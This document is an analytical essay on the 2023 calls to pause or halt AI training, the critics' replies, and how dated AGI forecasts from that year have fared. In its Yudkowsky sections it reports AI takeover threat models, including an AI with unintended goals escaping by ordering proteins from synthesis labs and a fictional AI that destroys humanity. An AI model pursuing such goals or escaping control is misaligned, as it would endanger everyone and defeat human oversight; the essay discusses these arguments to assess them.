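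Marcus is the clearest case of a signer who did not expect AGI soon. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that he still considered language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. His near-term worry was "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that companies deploy widely and connect to other software. He argued that the harm a system can do depends less on its intelligence than on its access, much as a person of modest intelligence could destroy the world if he had the nuclear codes. A colleague had asked him whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI. Marcus thought there were plenty of risks to worry about, and that criticising people for worrying about the wrong kind helped nobody. Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* reported that he did not sign a shorter statement on extinction risk released a couple of months later.

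Bengio's reasons for signing did depend on the pace of progress. In *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute he directed, he spoke of an "unexpected acceleration" and said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. His statement is evidence that at least one leading researcher had changed his mind about the speed of progress. But the signatures as a whole are poor evidence of what AI researchers expected, and it would be unfair to say Marcus or Vardi was wrong if AGI did not arrive soon.

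### The critics and the institute's replies

Some of the angriest critics were people whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote, on the risks of AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", includes the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames the people and corporations that deploy automated systems for AI's harms, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

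The institute replied in its FAQ that it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that people could work on both kinds of problem. It had supported the European Union's AI Act, for example. This is a fair answer to critics who said it was indifferent to present harms, but the letter could still have drawn attention away from them.

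Tegmark's defence of the citations was weaker. He told Reuters that citing someone meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question. But Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in that footnote, objected to the sentence itself, which was about human-competitive intelligence. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes her as saying that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make such risks worse.

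Responding to concerns about hype, the institute said that current systems could already compete with humans at a very wide variety of tasks. It also argued that the harms from these systems did not depend on whether people called them AGI. In 2022, for instance, researchers had shown that a model designed to find medicines could suggest chemical weapons instead.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the limits of AI, made a more detailed case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They thought the letter had the right subjects but the wrong version of each:

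| Subject | The letter's concern, as they saw it | The problem they considered real |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Floods of deliberate propaganda | People trusting false answers; the news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted with an automated tool |
| Work | AI making all jobs obsolete | Companies gaining power over workers and using artists' work without payment |
| Safety | Loss of control over civilisation | Hackers exploiting AI assistants to steal data or take harmful actions |

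They argued that the hard part of disinformation had always been distributing it, not producing it. They also thought containment was hopeless, because the knowledge needed to build language models was widespread and the cost was falling quickly. One compressed model, about as capable as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air.

The institute's FAQ partly answers this. It asked only for a pause in the largest training runs, which few companies could afford, and did not propose recalling models already in circulation. GPT-3 was almost three years old by then, so the laptop example is better evidence of how long a lead might last than of a six-month pause being impossible. The example does support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that restricting the leading developers could only delay wide access to such models.

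Kapoor and Narayanan also made a testable claim about pace. They wrote that increases in model size were "no longer the primary driver" of improvements in usefulness and capabilities, and that new abilities and risks would come mainly from connecting models to other software. In its FAQ, the institute described training compute as a good proxy for a model's power. This is nearly the opposite claim, but not exactly, because developers can also use more training compute without making a model larger. If Kapoor and Narayanan were right, a pause in large training runs would have slowed progress much less than the institute hoped. They would be wrong if the main gains after March 2023 came from using more compute to train models.

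LeCun and Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur, objected to the whole idea of a pause. In April they held an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*. The transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, shows that they agreed on most points. LeCun compared the proposal to the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press, and said governments should regulate products and leave research alone. But he also described OpenAI's work as product development, not research, which makes his objection less clear, since the pause was aimed at companies like OpenAI. He could still argue that governments should regulate the release of products but not the training of models.

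Ng thought a pause would delay valuable uses in health care and education. He also thought a voluntary pause couldn't work because companies and countries were competing too hard, and that a government ban would be "terrible innovation policy". The institute believed the companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. That describes the problem well but doesn't explain how to get the commitment. Even Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies.

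The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists could agree to stop. Biologists had halted some experiments before the conference, where they set rules for research that combined DNA from different organisms. Ng rejected the analogy, saying that an engineered virus could plausibly escape and infect people, while an AI escape was implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". The institute had claimed only that a scientific community had once paused and then made great progress. Still, the biologists paused because they took the danger seriously, whereas many AI researchers in 2023 didn't take the danger of AI seriously.

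The underlying disagreement was about timelines. LeCun had no doubt that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain "in the next few decades", but thought they were not close. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies still had no fully self-driving cars. He said that designing safety measures for human-level AI was premature, like designing seat belts before anyone had invented the car. Yet Bengio told the US Senate in July that LeCun was among the leading researchers who had revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

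Ng spoke of a journey of 30 to 50 years and asked what good a six-month pause would do at the start of it. His objection is weaker if the journey is much shorter, since six months is 1% of 50 years but 10% of five. On timing, the institute replied only that it assumed AGI would come sooner than many expected. Ng's objection also has less force against signers like Marcus, who wanted more time to deal with the AI that companies were already deploying.

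## What was the argument for halting training altogether?

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March 2023, TIME published his essay calling for all large AI training runs to stop worldwide, with no end date. Yudkowsky had founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, but he soon came to fear what one would do. Collier credits him with founding the field of AI safety, even in *More Was Possible*, a critical review of his later book.

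Yudkowsky was pessimistic before GPT-4. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes an April 2022 post in which he called survival "unattainable". GPT-4 may have added to his sense of urgency, but he had already reached his main conclusion.

### Why six months seemed useless

The pause letter was about AI that competes with people, but Yudkowsky was worried about AI that is smarter than people. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built such a system under anything like the conditions at the time, and he called this the "obvious" result.

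He first argues that nobody knows how to make an AI care about human beings. Developers can train a model to behave well, but they can't tell what its goals are from its parameters. An AI that didn't care about people could kill them without hating them, simply because it had another use for the atoms they are made of.

Yudkowsky thought people would certainly lose a conflict with a superhuman AI. He compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program much stronger than any human player. He argued that keeping the AI inside a computer would not help for long, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences emailed by customers, and an AI could place such orders too.

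Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argued that the first serious failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He guessed that making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long as the 60-odd years that AI research had taken to reach GPT-4. The proposed six-month pause would provide less than 2% of those 30 years. He also saw no serious plan for using the time. OpenAI intended to have future AI systems do the safety research, and he thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all.

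According to Yudkowsky, many researchers privately shared his fear but kept working because others would carry on if they quit. He therefore wanted governments to step in.

### What he wanted governments to do

Under his proposal, governments would close all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, and stop all large training runs, including their own and their militaries'. They would also cap the compute anyone could use for training and lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a fixed cap would allow models that would originally have needed 32 times as much compute.

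He considered one exception, for AI trained only on biology problems and not on text from the internet. He later explained that he hoped for ways to make people more intelligent, since smarter people might have a better chance of solving the problem.

Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce the ban by tracking every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, they should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. Some readers took this as a call for violence or for nuclear strikes, and Yudkowsky added clarifications over the next two days. He said he meant lawful force, like that used to enforce any law or treaty, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981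 strike on an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal.

### Which premises depended on timing

The TIME essay draws two separate conclusions. The first is that building superintelligence under present conditions would probably kill everyone, which could be true whether someone builds it in 2027 or 2127. The second is that governments should stop training now, which requires some view about how quickly AI is advancing.

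| Premise | Does it depend on timing? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people | No, though research could eventually make it false |
| People would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI | No |
| The first attempt has to succeed | Not on the date, but perhaps on how abruptly AI improves |
| Companies will not stop by themselves | No |
| Nobody can calculate when AI will become dangerous | No, but it makes any date uncertain |
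| Making superintelligence safe could take 30 years or more | Yes |
| Superhuman AI could arrive before then | Yes |

Yudkowsky gave no date for the arrival of superhuman AI. The closest he came was quoting an email from his partner about a child, Nina, who had lost her first tooth, and writing of the grief of thinking that she would not get the chance to grow up. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so this suggests that he saw a serious danger of disaster by about 2035. It would be unfair to score this as though he had named the year, since it is inferred from a passage about grief.

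The case for stopping immediately does not require confidence that dangerous AI is near. If nobody can tell when AI will become dangerous, even a modest chance that it happens within 30 years might justify a halt. But someone who was sure that superintelligence was a century away could agree with Yudkowsky about extinction and still see no reason to stop training in 2023.

### Why his warnings can't be scored like forecasts

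Yudkowsky mentioned GPT-5 by name in a digression about whether AI systems might be conscious. He thought GPT-4 was probably just imitating the talk of self-awareness in its training text, though nobody understood it well enough to know. If GPT-5 turned out to be "the same size of giant capability step as from GPT-3 to GPT-4", he thought people could no longer justifiably say it was "probably not self-aware" and would have to say they didn't know.

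This is not a prediction that GPT-5 would be self-aware, that the step would be that large, or that GPT-5 would arrive soon. It is also not part of the argument about extinction, since Yudkowsky wrote that the danger did not depend on whether AI could be conscious.

A dated forecast is simple to score. One common method, the Brier score, is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gave a 90% chance of AGI by a certain date, and saw the date pass without it, would score 0.81, which is very bad.

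A warning of the form "if A happens, B will follow" can be judged only once A has happened. For GPT-5, one would first have to decide whether the step from GPT-4 was as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and there is no agreed measure for that. One would then have to decide what people could justifiably believe about the model's self-awareness, for which there is no accepted test.

The warning about extinction is harder still. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the fact that people are still alive does not refute it. If it is right, nobody will be left to record the result. To turn it into a forecast, one would have to add a probability that someone builds superintelligence by a given year:

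$$P(\text{built, then extinction}) = P(\text{built by that year}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{built by that year}).$$

Suppose two people both think extinction is 95% likely if anyone builds superintelligence by 2030. If one sees a 10% chance that someone will build it by then and the other sees a 60% chance, their overall estimates of extinction from it are 9.5% and 57%. They differ greatly on the danger this decade, even though they fully agree with Yudkowsky's warning.

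A probability without a date isn't very useful. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once told the columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, which gives no time frame narrower than Roose's lifetime.

### The replies, and how well they held up

Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*, found Yudkowsky's position more coherent than the pause letter. He was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, though he wrote for himself. He put four questions to the letter's signers, and thought that Yudkowsky had a straightforward answer to each:

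| Aaronson's question | The answer he thought Yudkowsky could give |
|---|---|
| Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press? | No, because AI could become to people what people are to orangutans |
| Why six months? | It is far too short, but better than nothing |
| When would it be safe to resume? | When researchers can explain mathematically why their AI won't do anything bad |
| Did you recently mock GPT as unimpressive? | No, it is very impressive, which is why it is frightening |

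Aaronson still wasn't persuaded. He saw too many gaps in a story that starts with training GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 and ends with the sudden death of everyone, and he could as easily imagine a story in which GPT-5 helps to save the world. One reader commented that Yudkowsky's plan didn't require near-certainty and that even odds would be enough. This is a fair point about the plan, but it doesn't fill the gaps Aaronson saw in the story.

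Yudkowsky's chess comparison fills some of the gaps in his argument. A beginner can be sure of losing to Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play, so Yudkowsky did not need to describe how a superintelligence would win. But the comparison applies only if a superhuman opponent already exists, and Aaronson was asking about the next one or two models. Yudkowsky's only answer to that was his claim that nobody could calculate where the threshold was. Two months later, Aaronson signed a much shorter warning about extinction.

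Even people who worried about AI objected to the proposed airstrikes. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. Others pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another commenter replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. Defenders of the plan also thought that if the major powers agreed to such a treaty, diplomacy and sanctions would probably be enough to stop smaller countries.

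If the chance of extinction was 20%, the plan might make sense, provided that the halt worked and the strikes were unlikely to lead to war. The commenters had little evidence on either point. Suppose that a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%. Even if a nuclear war were as bad as extinction, the halt would be worth up to ten percentage points of extra risk of war, leaving aside the benefits of AI that people would give up.

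Another objection was the loss of those benefits. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quotes Matt Parlmer, founder of a machine-tool company, who argued that a shutdown would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. The exception for biology partly answers this, but Yudkowsky said he would drop it immediately if it complicated the ban even slightly.

### The milder alarms of that spring

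Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, announced in early May that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was clearer than Yudkowsky about how fast AI might advance, and he asked for much less. Allyn (2023), in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, reports that Hinton had long thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be only five.

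Part of Hinton's reason was a comparison with the brain, which Hamilton (2023) describes in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the models behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion, yet Hinton thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that it might have a better way of learning. He also told a conference that when one copy of a model learns something, all the other copies can have it at once, as Brown recounts in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. These are reasons to think that AI could surpass people with less hardware than he had assumed, but they don't show how many years that would take.

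Hinton did not sign the pause letter because he thought the research would happen in China instead. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic" and saying that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety. Yet when he announced his departure, he had said companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. He most likely thought restraint was desirable but unattainable. He also doubted that anyone could detect secret work on AI, the problem Yudkowsky hoped to solve by tracking chips.

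On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement gives no date or probability and proposes no policy. The press release refers to "advanced, future AI systems", which could mean systems anywhere from two to fifty years away.

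That vagueness let people with very different timelines sign. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signers thought the danger was distant and depended on a major scientific advance, as Lazar and his co-authors suspected most did, then the harms AI was already causing were more urgent.

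This was a good challenge to the executives who signed and kept training models. But a person could also think that the danger was perhaps ten years away and that preparing would take most of that time. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued similarly, noting that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19.

### What the 2025 book kept and changed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its main claim is the one Yudkowsky made in 2023, but worded more strongly. In TIME, he had mostly called extinction the "most likely" result, whereas the book says everyone "will die" if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. A largely sympathetic *Book Review* on the LessWrong forum would add "probably" to that claim. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty is also less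 certain than the book, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome".

The authors expect AI to have the wrong goals because developers grow a model by training it and do not design its behaviour directly. Training a system to succeed tends to make it act as if it wants things, and the authors expect it to end up with strange aims that its developers never intended. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, run tests and make changes.

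The proposed ban has also become more specific. In the example treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, training runs above $10^{22}$ operations require monitoring and runs above $10^{24}$ are illegal. GPT-3, at about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, would require monitoring. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 21 times the legal limit, so the treaty would forbid training runs of that size, whereas the pause letter would have let developers keep training models as powerful as GPT-4. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, describes many of its own thresholds as guesses.

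Yudkowsky and Soares still decline to say when superintelligence will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, also on the website, they separate "easy calls and hard calls", and they think predicting that superintelligence will come is an easy call but predicting when is a hard one. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also point out that skilled forecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one that year.

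This is a reasonable position, but it means the book made no forecast that slow or fast progress could confirm or refute. The same is true of its story about Sable, a fictional AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and goes on to destroy humanity. The book never says when, or whether, events would follow that course.

Collier argues that the book's case also depends on how abruptly AI improves. If AI jumps from below human ability to far above it, developers may well get only one chance to make it safe. If it improves gradually, they can study each generation and apply what they learn to the next. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump. He and Soares hold that even with gradual progress there must be a first AI capable of killing everyone, and that tests on weaker systems can't show how it will behave. There would be a first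 such AI, but the smaller the step up to it, the more those earlier tests should reveal about it.

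## What dated forecasts were made in 2023, and how did they turn out?

In 2023, an entrepreneur passed on a rumour that OpenAI would finish GPT-5 by December, OpenAI's leaders wrote about what might happen within ten years, and the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outdo people at everything. Two forecasters who had bet on slow progress in 2022 gave up their bets in 2023, long before the bets were due.

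### The scoring rule

The same rule applies to every forecast below, whether it predicted fast or slow progress. A forecast is testable only if it has both a checkable event and a deadline. It is right if the event happens by the deadline, wrong if the deadline passes first, and open until one of these happens.

Each probability forecast gets a Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so any score above that is worse than a coin toss. A good forecaster can still get a bad score on a single forecast, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

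A forecast of "five to 20 years" is wrong only if the event happens in less than five years or still hasn't happened after 20. A median date, which the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after, is scored by how many years early or late the event comes.

Claims that something "could" happen, or is "conceivable", by a certain date are hard to score. They aren't wrong if the event doesn't happen, so they can't be called right if it does. They count as untestable unless the forecaster also made clear that they expected the event.

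### The rumour about GPT-5

On 27 March 2023 Siqi Chen tweeted that he had been told GPT-5 was "scheduled to complete training this december" and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. Chen did not work at OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans*, he had co-founded a financial software company and had been a vice president at a food delivery service.

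The claim about training was wrong. OpenAI denied within days that it had started training GPT-5, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The rumour was not absurd when Chen passed it on. Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4's main training run took only about 100 days, so OpenAI could have started in the summer and finished by December.

The claim about AGI is untestable. Chen soon added that it was not a consensus view inside OpenAI, but that "non zero people there" believed it. He also predicted that everyone would debate whether GPT-5 was AGI, "which means it will" be. GPT-4 already met that standard, because researchers were arguing about the "Sparks" paper that same week.

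Chen had written about the end of GPT-5's training, but as the rumour spread, Fox Business reported that OpenAI was expected to release the model later that year. GPT-4 had come out seven months after its training ended. *OpenAI in hot seat over GPT-4 successor ambitions* (Bourne, 2023) repeated a report that OpenAI expected to release GPT-4.5 in September or October. That was also wrong, since GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025.

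### A bet on slow progress

In April 2022 a forum post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, and that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour.

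Tomás B. accepted the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500. At those odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even. Barnett wrote at the time that he expected to lose it, so the bet doesn't show which outcome he thought most likely.

The small number of takers is also weak evidence about what people believed. Several readers pointed out that someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030 has little use for a payout in 2030. Someone who expects to survive would earn 33% over nearly eight years on the second bet, and an index fund might well beat that.

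Barnett changed his mind in stages, mostly before GPT-4. A jump in scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems, led him to download the questions. He found many routine, and discovered that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

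Barnett also went through the milestones one by one and explained what he had got wrong:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Met by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | Guessing gets 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years | On average, yes, starting with GPT-4; in every subject, unclear |
| A training run of over $10^{30}$ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Compute was doubling every six months, which would easily be enough | Unclear |
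| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need no sophisticated intuition | Yes, o1 in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its tests | Unclear |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been told | Yes, July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at about human speed | Still a sound prediction | No |
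| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was lower than he had realised | No |

Barnett and Besiroglu stood to lose both bets if AI reached two milestones. They would therefore have lost in July 2025, when AI won Olympiad gold, if they hadn't already conceded.

Barnett's loss is less clear as evidence about AGI. One reader argued that he should now accept the original claim of three to seven years, since he had offered the bet as a test of it. Barnett disagreed. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and he thought regulation, war and other obstacles could delay it even if the software was impressive.

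The two milestones that AI clearly missed both involve the physical world, which fits Barnett's view that doing well on benchmarks is a long way from transforming the economy. Other readers had objected from the start that these milestones were irrelevant to danger, because an AI could attack financial systems or computer networks without knowing how to wash dishes. Both points seem right to us. The bet fairly tested how fast AI would improve at exams, but it was a poor way to judge when AI would become dangerous.

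In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, Barnett said he would bet weakly on transformative AI before 2039, leaving aside coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and the chance that his whole approach was mistaken. That forecast is still open.

### What the prediction markets and the Olympiad showed

Manifold is a website where people trade on questions using play money, and the price serves as a probability. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put the pair's chance of winning the 2026 bet at 8%. That earns an excellent Brier score of about 0.006, but the forecast was easy by then because both men had conceded and AI had already passed the MATH milestone.

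The Olympiad was a harder test because forecasters gave their probabilities years in advance. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at more than 16%, while Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put it below 8%. To count, the AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits.

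| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | over 16% | below 0.71 |
| Christiano | under 8% | above 0.84 |
| Skilled forecasters cited by Yudkowsky and Soares | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky did best, but all of them did much worse than a coin toss. Even he, the person most alarmed about AI, thought the result unlikely. One event can't show that he is generally a better forecaster than the others.

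Forecasts over a single year were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews predictions for five benchmarks related to AI research. The median forecast was mostly accurate. The typical participant was a junior AI professional who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2040, but these fairly short timelines evidently did not lead the group to exaggerate the next year's scores. The forecasters had current scores to start from, which made their task much easier than predicting an Olympiad medal several years ahead.

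### Hinton, OpenAI and Amodei

Hinton gave several estimates, which differed slightly. The most widely quoted was "maybe only five years", from May 2023. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* gives his view as five to 20 years until AI is smarter than people, or between 2028 and 2043. That forecast is still open, and it can turn out to be wrong because the "maybe" in his statements applies only to the number of years.

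In early 2024 he put the chance of AI becoming smarter than people within 20 years at 50%, according to Analytics India Magazine. That forecast was slower than it looked beside his earlier range, because it left even odds that people would still be ahead in 2044. The same article gives shorter estimates for superintelligence, one year from Musk and five from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Musk's deadline passed in early 2025 without a superintelligence. Huang's runs to early 2029.

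In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Reporting this as a ten-year forecast would have been misleading. They gave no probability, so the claim could still be true even if nothing of the kind happens by May 2033. They also didn't specify a measure of productive activity, so it would be hard to say when AI had matched a large corporation. The claim is untestable, though it gave them a reason to start planning for superintelligence in 2023.

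In August 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human", even to someone who talked to it for an hour. He said this "could happen", which would be untestable on its own, but he also said the main thing that would stop it would be companies or governments slowing AI down for safety reasons. So he apparently expected it to happen by August 2026 if they didn't slow AI down.

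Patel interviewed him again in early 2026 and told him he had been right, according to the transcript of *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. This is one interviewer's judgment, not a controlled test, but it is reasonable because an hour's conversation does little to expose a model's inability to remember what it learned last week.

Patel was still dissatisfied, since he had assumed that an AI which met this standard could do a large part of office work. Amodei had not promised that, and in 2023 he had warned that the model might not change how the economy worked or take over most AI research. He said that companies need time to fit new software into their work, and that an AI has to be good enough to speed up the work of the best experts, not just better than an average person. In the same interview, though, he said he suspected that all the important thresholds would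 come "within a few years". That forecast is too vague to score, but it would have led many listeners to expect more than they got by 2026.

Patel also asked Amodei about his statement to the US Senate the week before that models were two to three years from potentially enabling large-scale biological attacks. Amodei said Anthropic had spent about six months with specialists, going through the steps an attacker would need. Models could sometimes supply the hard-to-find practical knowledge but still made things up. He saw a substantial risk that this would change in two or three years, and said "it could be 50-50". A 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so we can't use it to judge how well he assessed the risk.

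### What AI researchers expected

The largest set of dated forecasts from 2023 comes from a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, the researchers collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of the people they reached took part. The researchers had run a similar survey in 2022 of people who had published at two of those venues.

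The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to assume that science continued without major disruption, and to consider whether such machines were possible, not whether anyone would use them. The second question was when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply.

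Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average reached a given probability:

| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of machines beating people at every task | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of machines beating people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
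| 50% chance of machines beating people at every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for tasks moved 13 years earlier in one year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were probably a large part of the reason, and the wider choice of venues does not seem to have mattered much. But for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their views about particular abilities.

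The last two rows of the table are even harder to reconcile. Respondents put the two dates 69 years apart, although occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues were not certain why. Respondents had to think about specific occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations, and this may have made full automation seem further off. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

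A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 weights the two equally, so it depends partly on the choice of averaging method, and using either wording alone would have moved it by many years. Expectations do seem to have shortened since 2022, because even the 34-year answer was below the previous survey's 37 years.

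None of the dates in the table has passed. The 10% forecast can be scored at the end of 2027. Its score will be 0.01 if machines still can't do everything better than humans, and 0.81 if they can.

The survey's forecasts about mathematics were much too slow. Researchers gave a median of 22 years (2045) for AI that could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years (2050) for AI that could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in 2026, as Aaronson noted that autumn. The proof met the first milestone 19 years early and arguably met the second 24 years early. An event can come well before a median without discrediting the forecast, but this proof came only about three years after the survey.

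The survey respondents were closer on programming. They gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Amodei said in his 2026 interview with Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, so AI had almost certainly reached this milestone by then.

A review of such forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cautions that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. This concern is sensible, but in mathematics the forecasters underestimated progress. Even after seeing GPT-4, AI professionals expected AI to take most of a generation to reach the level it reached in 2026.

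### Sceptics under the same rule

In April 2023, Ng predicted that AGI was 30 to 50 years away, which puts it between 2053 and 2073. His forecast is still open, but AGI before 2053 would prove it wrong. It doesn't overlap with Hinton's range of 2028 to 2043, so at most one of them can be right, assuming they meant roughly the same thing by an AI smarter than people. LeCun expected machines to equal people in every domain in "the next few decades". Like Amodei's "few years", this has no end date, so it can't be tested.

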